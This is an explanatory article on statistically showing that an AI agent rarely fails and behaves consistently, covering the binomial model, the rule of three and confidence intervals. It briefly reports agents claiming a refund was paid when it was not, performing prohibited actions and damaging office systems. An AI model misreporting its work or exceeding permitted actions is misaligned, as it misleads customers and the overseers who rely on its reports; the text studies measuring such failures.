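# Showing statistically that an AI agent rarely fails and behaves consistently from run to run

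## What has to be shown, and the model behind the calculations

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as databases, browsers or payment systems. Before a company gives an agent work such as answering customers or updating records, someone has to show that the agent is reliable enough. One successful demonstration is weak evidence, because the same agent can complete a task correctly once and fail it the next time. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of agents on everyday office work, the best agent solved 84.0% of 94 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 50.0% all three times. On half of the tasks with mixed results, a failed attempt included something the task prohibited.

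Showing that an agent is reliable means estimating probabilities from a limited number of tests. Most of the methods are older than AI. Manufacturers use them to decide from a sample whether to accept a batch of parts.

### The refund agent

Suppose a company wants an agent to decide customer refunds. The agent reads a request, looks up the order and the refund policy, and pays or refuses. The company will deploy the agent only if at most 1% of its decisions are wrong.

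A test case is a specific task and a rule for deciding whether the result is acceptable. A run is one attempt by the agent at one test case, and testers can run the same case many times. Anthropic's 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* includes a sample case in which a frustrated customer wants a refund. The agent has to verify the customer's identity, keep the refund to 100 or less and send a confirmation. The system's records must also show a processed refund and a resolved ticket.

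The check on the records matters because an agent's closing message can be false. For the refund agent, a run fails if the agent pays a refund the policy forbids, refuses one the policy grants, or tells the customer the money is on its way without having sent it. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested sixteen systems on customer-service and sales tasks and found 650 runs in which the agent's reply passed its check but the run as a whole failed.

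The failure rate p is the probability that a run fails on a task drawn at random from a stated population, here all the refund requests the agent will meet. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) models this in two steps. A task is first drawn at random, and the agent then succeeds or fails with a probability specific to that task. So p is an average over tasks, and it depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the agent. Suppose the agent gets 0.5% of routine requests wrong and 10% of unusual ones. If 5% of requests are unusual, p is 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10%, or just under 1%, and the agent meets the target. If 10% are unusual, p is 1.45% and the same agent misses it.

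The target is the highest failure rate that the people approving the agent will accept. They have to choose it, because it can't be calculated. One percent might be tolerable for small refunds but far too high for large ones. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems under risk regulation, treats the acceptable failure rate as a normative decision for the authorities. It draws a comparison with aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which came out of decades of expert deliberation.

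### Two questions and one average

The company needs to know how often the agent fails across all the requests it will receive, and whether it does the same thing when a request is repeated. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give the example of an airline agent that approves a refund on three of five attempts and denies it on the other two, although the query and policy are the same each time. Customers in identical circumstances would get different answers, and the airline could face complaints and legal claims.

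Two agents can have the same average failure rate but differ in how consistently they behave from run to run. For example, two refund agents might each fail 10% of the time. The erratic agent has a 10% chance of failing each time it runs, whatever the request. The blind-spot agent always fails on one tenth of requests, such as those involving a gift card, and never fails on the rest. If testers run a large number of cases five times each, they can expect the following results.

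| | Erratic agent | Blind-spot agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 10% | 10% |
| Cases with five correct decisions | 59% | 90% |
| Cases with both correct and wrong decisions | 41% | none |
| Cases with five wrong decisions | 0.001% | 10% |

If the testers had run each case only once, they could not have told the two agents apart by their pass-or-fail results, however many cases they used. Both agents fail on a randomly drawn request with probability 10%.

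The company would handle the two agents differently. It can send gift-card requests to an employee and let the blind-spot agent handle everything else, but the erratic agent's failures aren't confined to a group of requests that could be removed in this way. Running the erratic agent three times and taking the majority decision would cut its failure rate to 2.8% if the runs were independent, but would not help the blind-spot agent. The average failure rate also doesn't show that customers with gift cards face a failure rate of 100% with the blind-spot agent.

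Real agents lie between these extremes. Banerjee and colleagues ran their 555 tasks three times. The leading system, Gemini 3.8 Flash, passed 480 tasks in both the second and third rounds, but 30 tasks switched between passing and failing. Its average success rate over the three rounds was 85.5%, and it passed 78.2% of tasks every time. A purely erratic agent with the same average would have passed about 63% of tasks every time, and a purely blind-spot agent 85.5%, so most of this system's failures came from tasks that were persistently hard for it.

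Different mixtures can also produce the same average. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of a guide to AI evaluation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes two sets of questions on which a group of language models scored roughly 83%. The models answered repeated questions more consistently on word problems about simple tables than on questions about whether an argument is logically valid, but their scores also varied more from one word problem to another. NIST also separates accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on all similar questions. The refund company cares about the latter, since its customers will not send in the test cases, and an average over the test cases is only an estimate of it.

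### The binomial model

Suppose the company draws 500 requests at random from the population, has the agent handle each of them once, and counts the wrong decisions. The count follows the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. A textbook chapter, Virginia Tech's *The Binomial Distribution*, gives the conditions: a fixed number of trials, two possible outcomes for each trial, and independent trials under identical conditions. If n is the number of tests and p the failure rate, the probability of exactly x failures is

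P(X = x) = C(n, x) · pˣ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ

The factor pˣ is the probability that x particular tests all fail, and (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ is the probability that all the others succeed. The coefficient C(n, x) = n! / (x! (n − x)!) is the number of ways to choose which x of the n tests fail.

The tests meet the condition of identical trials even though refund requests differ in difficulty, as long as each test uses a freshly drawn request. Before the draw, every test has the same probability p of failing, whether the agent is erratic or has a blind spot.

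An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1% is expected to fail five times in 500 tests. The formula gives a probability of about 74% for three to seven failures, and 4.0% for zero or one. An agent at the limit can therefore occasionally have an observed failure rate of 0.2% or less, when its true rate is 1%.

### Confidence, false approval and power

Testers know the count and want to know p, so they use the formula in reverse. They find the failure rate at which the observed count or a lower one would have a probability of only 5%. That rate is the 95% upper confidence bound, which falls below the true failure rate in at most 5% of tests. *Available Guardrails* (2026), a paper on certifying the error rates of machine-learning systems, uses the natural decision rule of certifying a system if the bound is no higher than the target.

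If the refund agent fails two of 500 tests, its observed failure rate is 0.4%, but the upper confidence bound is 1.25%, which is too high for the company to approve the agent. With one failure, the bound is 0.95%, and the company can approve it. The rule therefore allows at most one failure in 500 tests.

A test of this kind can go wrong in two ways. False approval means accepting an agent whose true failure rate is too high, and manufacturers call its probability the consumer's risk. False rejection means turning down an agent whose true failure rate is acceptable, and its probability is the producer's risk. In manufacturing, NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* gives typical values between 1% and 20% for each. Statistics books often call these Type I and Type II errors, but which error gets which label depends on the presumption the test starts from. NIST's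 Type I error is rejecting a good batch, but in a test that starts from the presumption that the agent is too unreliable, the Type I error is false approval.

Power is the probability that a good agent passes, which is one minus the probability of false rejection. It is higher for better agents. Under the rule of at most one failure in 500 tests, an agent with a failure rate just over 1% passes about 4% of the time, so the rule protects the company well against false approval. But an agent with a failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, passes only 29% of the time, and even at 0.2% the power is only 74%. A company that considers only false approval when setting its rule may reject most of the agents it would have been happy to use.

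In the statement "95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%", the 95% describes how often the method gives a correct statement over a long series of uses. People commonly misread it as the probability that this particular agent meets the target. The agent's failure rate is a fixed number, so it is either below 1% or not. Jerzy Neyman, who set out the theory of confidence intervals in 1937, rejected the misreading from the start. He supposed that a sample had already given limits of 1 and 2, asked whether the unknown quantity now lay between them with the stated probability, and said the answer was "obviously in the negative". *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) includes the mistake in its list of 25 misinterpretations, and *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* (2025) still counts it among the most common.

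Suppose the company tests 100 candidate agents, of which 90 have failure rates just over 1% and ten have failure rates of 0.5%. Under the rule above, it can expect to approve between three and four of the bad agents (4% of 90) and about three of the good ones (29% of ten). More than half of the approved agents would miss the target, even though the company applied the statistics correctly and every approval came with 95% confidence. If most of the candidates had been good, nearly all of the approvals would have been right.

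To state a probability about one agent, the company would first have to say how likely it thinks various failure rates are. Statisticians call this a prior distribution, and methods that use one are Bayesian. It would be a similar mistake to think that if a test has 90% power, a rejected agent has a 10% chance of being good.

### Four assumptions

Greenland and colleagues stress that the 95% holds only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct, including those about data collection. The arithmetic does not check these assumptions. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies statistical certificates for agents that attempt multi-step tasks, notes that its own results also depend on assumptions that audits do not test. The calculation for the refund agent depends on four assumptions.

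1. The test cases resemble real use. If the company tests mostly routine requests and its customers send many unusual ones, the bound applies to a population that the agent will never meet. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, more runs cannot correct an unrepresentative mix.

2. The runs are independent. Ten runs on each of 50 requests carry less information about p than single runs on 500 requests, unless all requests are equally hard for the agent. Testers who count repeats as new cases get a margin of error that is too small, by a factor of about 2.9 in a simulated example from Milletarì and Kundu.

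3. The agent does not change during or after the test. Anthropic counts the software around a model as part of the agent, so a new model version or a rewritten set of instructions produces an agent whose failure rate nobody has measured. The company's databases and tools may change too, and for this reason Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating the tests at regular intervals.

4. The grader is right. The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether a run succeeded. If it overlooks wrong refunds, the agent seems safer than it is, and if it marks correct decisions as wrong, a good agent may fail the test. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a widely used set of simulated customer-service tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

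## How many tests without a failure are enough

If those four assumptions hold, the simplest plan is to run a fixed number of tests and approve the agent only if it passes them all. Liang (2026), in *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems*, lists "zero critical safety failures" in the test suite as a typical condition for releasing a system built on a language model, but warns that meeting it does not prove that the probability of such a failure is zero. The condition means little without a stated number of tests. An agent that fails one time in twenty has a 60% chance of passing ten tests in a row, and almost no chance of passing 200.

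### From a target to a number of tests

An agent with failure rate p gets through one test with probability 1 − p, and through n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The company wants an agent right at the limit to have at most a 5% chance of passing, so it needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and therefore turns the inequality round, gives

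n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For the refund agent's target of 1%, the right-hand side is −2.9957 / −0.01005, or 298.07, so the company needs 299 tests without a failure. An agent with a higher failure rate has a smaller chance of passing, so the 5% limit holds for every agent that misses the target. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) does the same calculation for false alarms by a detector of AI-written text. For a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the result is 2,994.2, so the detector needs 2,995 documents without a false alarm.

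| Target | Clean tests needed, 95% confidence | Clean tests needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

A target failure rate a tenth as high requires about ten times as many tests. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% requires only about 54% more.

The 95% column is close to 3 divided by the target because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3 and, for small p, that of 1 − p is very nearly −p. This simplifies the formula to n ≈ 3/p. Equivalently, n tests without a failure give an upper confidence bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The exact 95% bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), and 3/n is always slightly higher, so the approximation is conservative. Even with only 20 tests the two are close, at 14% and 15% respectively.

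### A warning from medicine

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and calls its origin unknown. The rule is usually credited to James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, who published *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* in a medical journal in 1983.

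Hanley and Lippman-Hand warned that a record without failures, such as a surgeon's series of operations without a death or an airline's history without a fatal accident, does not mean the risk is zero. How much risk it rules out depends on the number of cases. In one of their examples, the standard contrast dye that radiologists inject causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a report on a new dye describes 167 patients without one. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new dye, which is twelve times the risk of the standard dye, so 167 patients are too few to show that the new dye is as safe.

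Surgeons kept making this mistake. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) collected published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series included an injury to a major blood vessel that cost the patient a limb or their life, but the upper bounds on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. The researchers called it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend an operation based on a single series.

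Tests of AI systems have the same weakness. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines eight public sets of harmful requests, which developers use to check whether a model refuses. A model that gives a harmful answer to one request in 1,000 would still pass all 313 requests in StrongREJECT 73% of the time, and all 520 in AdvBench 59% of the time. Seven of the eight sets are large enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, but none is large enough to support a claim of 0.1%. The largest has 2,100 requests, and a test on it with no failures gives an upper bound of 0.14%.

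Agent tests are often far smaller, because each run takes many steps. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), an audit of damage done by office agents, many of the tasks given to one model had only eight runs. For a task with no damage in eight runs, the audit gives an upper limit of 36.9% on the probability of damage. That limit comes from a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% error on the upper side. The one-sided bound is still 31%. On another task in the same audit, the model did damage in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, eight runs would show no damage about a quarter of the time.

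### Allowing a few failures

If the company allows no failures, it will reject many good agents. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5%, half the refund company's limit, has only a 22% chance (0.995²⁹⁹) of getting through 299 tests without a failure. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, would be rejected 26% of the time.

It can reduce this waste by running more tests and tolerating some failures. The upper confidence bound then needs a more general formula. *RubricWorld* (2026), which uses such bounds to decide whether to accept changes to an automatic grader, gives it for x failures in n tests:

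upper bound = Beta⁻¹(1 − α; x + 1, n − x)

This is a percentile of the beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, and spreadsheets can calculate it. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05, so with x = 0 the formula reduces to 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For each number of failures x, the company can find the smallest n that brings the bound down to 1% or less.

| Failures allowed | Tests needed for a 1% target, 95% confidence | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% |
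|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |

All four plans give an agent at the 1% limit just under a 5% chance of passing, so they protect customers equally well. Allowing the first failure adds 174 tests, and allowing the third adds 145. For an agent at 0.1%, allowing a single failure provides most of the improvement in its chance of passing. An agent at 0.5% is more likely to be rejected than to pass even with 773 tests, because distinguishing a rate from one twice as high takes a lot of data. A company that expects its agent to be only slightly better than the target should choose a plan before testing that limits both the chance of passing a bad agent and the chance of rejecting a good one, as manufacturers do with acceptance sampling.

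For other small targets, dividing 4.74, 6.30 or 7.75 by the target gives the approximate number of tests for one, two or three failures.

### Why the allowance has to come first

Testers have to choose a row of the table before they see any results. Suppose the company plans 299 tests, sees one failure, and continues to 473 because one failure would have been acceptable there. With this policy, an agent with a 1% failure rate has a 5.0% chance of passing the first 299 tests without a failure and a 2.6% chance of failing once in those tests but not in the next 174, so its total chance of approval is 7.6%. If the company is also willing to go on to 628 and then 773 tests, the chance of false approval rises to about 11%. Some methods let testers look at results along the way, but they set stricter limits at each look to keep the overall chance of false approval at 5%.

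Under the zero-failure plan, testing can stop at the first failure, since the agent can no longer pass. A repaired agent is a new agent, so its count of tests without a failure starts again from zero. It also needs fresh test cases, because the developers may have fitted the repair to the old ones.

Testing repeated revisions of an agent makes a misleading pass more likely, even when each version gets new cases. If developers revise an agent ten times but its failure rate stays at 1%, and they test each version on 299 new cases, the chance that at least one version passes without a failure is about 40%. Readers of a clean final result therefore need to know how many versions were tested before it.

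### Whether a prior may shorten the test

The confidence bound uses only the test results. A Bayesian calculation also uses a prior distribution, and the company could approve the agent once the calculated probability that it meets the target reaches 95%.

Two priors are common when people want to assume little about the failure rate. The uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, while the Jeffreys prior puts more weight near 0% and 100%. Both are beta distributions, Beta(1, 1) and Beta(½, ½). Each test without a failure adds one to the second parameter, so n such tests turn them into Beta(1, n + 1) and Beta(½, n + ½).

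| Target | Confidence bound | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 58 | 38 |
| 1% | 299 | 298 | 191 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,994 | 1,920 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 29,955 | 19,207 |

The uniform prior reduces the number of tests needed by exactly one, while the Jeffreys prior reduces it by more than a third because it gives more weight to low failure rates. Before any testing, the Jeffreys prior gives a 6.4% probability that the failure rate is below 1%, compared with 1% under the uniform prior. After 191 tests without a failure, a company would be 95% sure that the agent meets its target if it used the Jeffreys prior, and 85% sure if it used the uniform prior.

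Kerman (2011) points out in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions* that supposedly neutral priors have the most influence when few events are observed, and a test without failures has none. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) favor the uniform prior in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*. They find that, among the common choices, only this prior and one proposed by Arnold Zellner agree with the rule of three.

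Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, reject both standard priors for this kind of problem because each puts half its probability on failure rates above 50%. Nobody would believe that of a new contrast dye, or of an agent that a company is seriously considering. "It is better to be candid than conservative," they write, and they recommend a prior that reflects what people know. For the new dye, they choose one with an average risk of 0.15%, the same as the old dye, and a 95% probability that the risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, their upper limit on the risk is 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three.

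Most of that difference comes from the prior. A company that used the same prior for its refund agent would be more than 95% sure of meeting a 1% target before running any tests. The shape of the prior also matters. With this prior, the average risk falls from 0.15% to 0.022% after the 167 patients, although a dye exactly as risky as the old one would have produced the same clean record 78% of the time.

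The two sides also offer different guarantees. If the company approves agents after 191 clean tests, an agent with a 1% failure rate passes 15% of the time, three times as often as under the 299-test plan. A Bayesian can reply that such agents may be rare, and the example of the 100 candidate agents showed how much their rarity matters. But then the approval depends on a belief about how rare they are, which the tests do little to check.

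The belief is easier to defend if it comes from records. Suppose the company has used an earlier version of the agent and decides that this experience is worth 100 clean tests of the new one. Its prior becomes Beta(1, 101), and the number of new tests falls from 298 to 198. People who dispute the prior can then investigate whether the old tests should count for the new version. When a developer who wants approval chooses the prior, the approver has good reason to insist on the full 299 tests. At the least, the developer should report the result with and without the prior.

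### A bound is not a forecast

Winkler and colleagues also object that people use the rule of three's upper bound in further calculations as though it were the best estimate, an objection that holds whatever one thinks of priors. One of the three researchers had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's cautious figure for the false-positive rate gives a 1.8% probability that the child has the disorder, while using their own estimate of that rate gives 5.3%.

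The refund company could make a similar mistake by ranking agents by their upper bounds. An agent with no failures in 100 tests (an upper bound of 2.95%) would look worse than one with two failures in 1,000 (0.63%), mainly because it has had fewer tests. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such bounds makes the result even more pessimistic.

The 3/n bound limits the average number of failures over many batches of n runs to three, so the next n runs can still have more than three. Tuyl and colleagues calculate that a limit of three for the next n runs holds with only between 87.5% and 93.75% confidence, and they suggest a limit of four.

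### Zero failures in 50 tests

Teams often use 50 tests without a failure as evidence, since they can write and check that many cases in a reasonable time. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then 5.8%. This supports a target of 6%, but a target of 5% would take 59 tests without a failure. The result is also good evidence that the agent isn't badly unreliable, because an agent that fails 10% of the time would pass all 50 tests only about once in 200 attempts.

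Passing 50 tests without a failure is weak evidence that the agent meets the refund company's 1% target. An agent with a failure rate of 1% passes all 50 tests 61% of the time, and one with a rate of 2% does so 36% of the time. The probability that the agent meets the target is 40% with the uniform prior and 69% with the Jeffreys prior, so any confidence would depend heavily on the choice of prior. If the company handles 10,000 requests a month, the results do not rule out 580 wrong decisions a month.

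The clean result also doesn't show how much damage a failure would do. A wrong refund of $10 and one of $10,000 each count as one failure. According to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, a record without failures limits the total risk from any agent only when combined with a model of the damage failures do.

The company can keep its 50 results and run 249 more cases, provided that the agent stays the same and a single failure still means rejection. Approval would then require 299 tests without a failure, just as if the company had planned that number from the start.

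## Confidence intervals for small test suites

If the refund agent fails two of 50 tests, its observed failure rate is 4%, but its true rate could be well above or below that. A confidence interval gives a lower and an upper limit for the true rate. Testers commonly use one of five methods to calculate it. For two failures in 50, the upper limit ranges from 9.4%, using the method most textbooks teach, to 14.2%.

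### Five methods

The Clopper–Pearson interval, published in 1934, applies the reasoning behind the upper confidence bound to both ends, with 2.5% in place of 5%. Its lower limit is therefore the failure rate at which two or more failures in 50 tests would have a probability of 2.5%. For x failures in n tests, with α = 0.05 for 95% confidence, the limits are

lower = Beta⁻¹(α/2; x, n − x + 1), upper = Beta⁻¹(1 − α/2; x + 1, n − x)

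The textbook method is the Wald interval. It relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution, the bell curve. With p̂ = x/n for the observed failure rate and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

p̂ ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The square root is the standard error, which measures how far the observed rate typically falls from the true rate. For the refund agent it is 2.8 percentage points, so the interval runs from −1.4% to 9.4%. The formula gives a negative lower limit for one, two or three failures in 50 tests, even though a failure rate cannot be negative.

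The larger problem is that the standard error uses the observed rate in place of the true one. When an agent is lucky and fails less often than usual, the estimate is too low and the interval is also too narrow. Edwin Wilson avoided this in 1927 by keeping the true rate p in the standard error. The limits of the Wilson interval are the two values of p that solve

(p̂ − p)² = z² · p(1 − p)/n

This is a quadratic equation, and its solutions are

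(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± (z√n/(n + z²)) · √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n))

This interval is centered on 7.3% because the first term has the same effect as adding about two failures and two successes to the results. In 1998, Alan Agresti and Brent Coull proposed a simpler version that adds the same imaginary results and then uses the Wald formula, with n + z² in place of n and (x + z²/2)/(n + z²) in place of p̂.

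The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts from the Jeffreys prior and takes the middle 95% of the distribution that results from combining it with the data:

lower = Beta⁻¹(α/2; x + ½, n − x + ½), upper = Beta⁻¹(1 − α/2; x + ½, n − x + ½)

When there are no failures, users set the lower limit to zero.

| Method | Two failures in 50 | No failures in 50 | Coverage if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
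| Wald | −1.4% to 9.4% | 0% to 0% | 39% |
| Wilson | 1.1% to 13.5% | 0% to 7.1% | 91% |
| Agresti–Coull | 0.3% to 14.2% | −1.4% to 8.5% | 99% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.5% to 13.7% | 0% to 7.1% | 99% |
| Jeffreys | 0.8% to 12.2% | 0% to 4.9% | 99% |

Coverage is the probability that the interval contains the true failure rate, so it should be about 95% for a 95% interval. The last column gives the coverage for 50 tests of an agent that fails 1% of the time.

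### How the Wald interval fails

If no test fails, p̂ and its standard error are both zero. The Wald interval then runs from 0% to 0%, whether the company ran five tests or 5,000, so it excludes the agent's true failure rate unless that rate is exactly zero.

For this reason, *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for agents that operate a computer. The paper says the interval's coverage is close to the stated level with as few as three runs, but this claim is too strong. If an agent fails 6% of the time, the Wilson interval from three runs contains the true rate only 83% of the time.

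The Wald interval can also fail with much larger test suites. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated its exact coverage for a given number of tests and true rate by adding up the probabilities of all the counts whose intervals contained the true rate. With 100 tests, the 95% Wald interval has 95.2% coverage if the true rate is 10.6%, but 91.1% if it is 10.7%.

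The jumps are larger when failures are rare. At a true failure rate of 0.5%, coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 tests, then drops to 79.2% at 592. The interval for one failure in 591 tests reaches just above 0.5%, while the interval for one in 592 ends just below it. An agent with this failure rate fails exactly once in about 15% of test suites this size, so adding one test makes all of those intervals miss the true rate. Coverage recovers to 94.8% at 953 tests and falls to 85.2% at 954.

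Textbooks often permit the Wald interval when the expected numbers of failures and successes are both at least five, or both at least ten. Brown and colleagues show that even in very large samples, coverage can be as low as 87.5% with a threshold of five and 92.6% with a threshold of ten.

### Error bars for language-model evaluations

People who evaluate language models have argued about the same formula. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, objected that developers usually published scores with no measure of uncertainty. For evals with "a large number of questions", the paper recommended the normal approximation, which is the average score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. When each result is either right or wrong, this is the Wald interval.

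Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT stands for the central limit theorem), tested this advice on small evaluations. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions) and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on smaller evaluations. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior had close to the right coverage at every size.

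They also calculated intervals for real results from a 20-question test in which agents spell out strings of letters using 26 tools, one for each letter. Some of the normal intervals had zero width, and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

The 92.5% figure is an average over all success rates, and it understates the problem for a reliable agent. If the refund agent fails 1% of the time and the company runs 100 tests, the Wald interval's coverage is only 63%, mainly because 37% of such 100-test runs have no failures.

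Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller less than their title suggests. Both want evaluators to publish error bars and accept the normal approximation for evaluations with thousands of independent questions. For a simple average, neither recommends the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the results. Miller considers it unnecessary, while Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals were too narrow. The bootstrap also doesn't work when an agent passes every test, since resampling 50 successes can only produce 50 successes.

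For evaluations with tens or hundreds of questions, Bowyer and colleagues would use a Wilson or Bayesian interval, while Miller applies the normal formula to a coding test with 164 questions. The choice hardly matters for a score like the one in Miller's invented example, where a model gets 83.6% on that test. The normal formula gives an interval from 77.9% to 89.3%, and Wilson's gives 77.2% to 88.5%.

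The choice of interval matters much more when failures are rare, even in a large evaluation. Miller suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions, based on the number needed to detect a difference of three percentage points between two models. But with 1,000 tests of an agent that fails 0.5% of the time, a 95% Wald interval contains the true failure rate only about 87% of the time. The expected number of failures, which is five in this example, is a better guide to whether the interval is reliable than the number of questions. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately avoid naming a sample size at which the normal approximation becomes safe.

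### One-sided bounds for approval

A two-sided 95% interval usually allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. An approval decision depends only on the upper end, because the company approves a bad agent when the upper limit is too low. A one-sided 95% bound therefore allows the whole 5% chance of error at the upper end. For two failures in 50 tests, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound is 12.1%, while the two-sided interval's upper limit is 13.7%.

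If the company used the two-sided interval for approval, it would in effect require 97.5% confidence. For a 1% target, it would need 368 tests without a failure instead of 299. Testers whose software reports only two-sided intervals can get the one-sided 95% bound from the upper end of a 90% interval.

The lower limit is useful for a different decision, such as whether the evidence is strong enough to withdraw an agent already in use. The methods can disagree here. After two failures in 50 tests, the Wilson interval starts at 1.1%, which seems to show that the agent misses its 1% target, but the Clopper–Pearson interval starts at 0.5% and so includes the target. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1% fails at least two of 50 tests 8.9% of the time, so the result is much weaker evidence that the agent misses its target than the Wilson limit suggests.

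A method can have good two-sided coverage and still give poor one-sided bounds because, as Brown and colleagues explain, errors at the two ends tend to cancel. *Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for a proportion* (2009) also notes that one-sided limits are harder to get right because the distribution of the observed rate is lopsided. When failures are rare, the observed rate cannot fall far below the true rate but can rise far above it.

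The effect on approvals is clearest when no test fails. Suppose the company approves the agent as soon as the one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate falls to 1%.

| Method for the one-sided bound | Clean tests needed for a 1% target | Chance that an agent at 1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 1 | 99% |
| Jeffreys | 191 | 15% |
| Wilson | 268 | 6.8% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 299 | 5.0% |

Only the Clopper–Pearson interval keeps the chance of false approval within the promised 5%. Brown and colleagues find that, in large samples, the Jeffreys interval has more accurate one-sided limits than Wilson's, apart from the jumps caused by whole-number counts. But that accuracy does not protect a company that has seen no failures, a case where they consider the standard Jeffreys upper limit too low and suggest using the Clopper–Pearson limit instead.

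### Guaranteed coverage or coverage that is right on average

Because the number of failures is a whole number, none of these methods can have exactly 95% coverage at every failure rate. The Clopper–Pearson interval has at least 95% coverage at every rate, and more than 95% at most rates. The coverage of the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals is sometimes above 95% and sometimes below, but close to 95% on average.

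Brown and colleagues call Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative". They argue that most statistical models are only approximately true, so people should read "95%" as "about 95%" and benefit from a narrower interval. They recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for up to 40 tests. For more than 40, they prefer Agresti–Coull because it is the simplest. However, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002), in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, found that it was the widest of the intervals they compared.

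Several statisticians objected in comments published with the 2001 paper. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued that too much coverage is better than too little, and that other methods can guarantee 95% with shorter intervals than Clopper–Pearson. *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions* (Agresti and Min, 2001) explains that a method can do this by using a single two-sided test instead of two one-sided tests with half the permitted error each. Brown and colleagues replied that the intervals Corcoran and Mehta favored were still up to 8% or 10% longer than those of Jeffreys or Wilson. The shorter guaranteed intervals do not help with approval, which uses a one-sided bound, because such a bound already puts all the permitted error on one end.

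*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) simulated samples of 10 to 250 with true success rates between 50% and 95%. The Wilson interval's coverage fell as low as 89%, while Agresti–Coull's never fell below 92.5%. Clopper–Pearson's coverage was almost always above 95%, and its intervals were only modestly wider. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulated evaluations with fewer than 100 items. Jeffreys and Wilson performed best on pass-or-fail results, and Arawjo made Wilson the default in a software package for analyzing evaluations.

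The Wilson interval is a sensible default for describing results. Someone who publishes hundreds of Wilson intervals, for agents with many different failure rates, will be right about 95% of the time, and the intervals will be narrower than ones with guaranteed coverage. The case for guaranteed coverage is stronger when a company is deciding whether to approve one agent. That agent's failure rate may be one where Wilson's coverage is poor, and good coverage at other rates does not protect the company's customers. With a 1% target, the guarantee requires 31 more failure-free tests than Wilson's bound. Brown and colleagues are right that other assumptions, such as representative test cases, may also be slightly wrong. But the company can easily avoid this error, while the others may be much harder to remove.

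### Choosing an interval

- To decide whether to approve an agent, use the one-sided Clopper–Pearson upper bound, at a confidence level chosen before testing.
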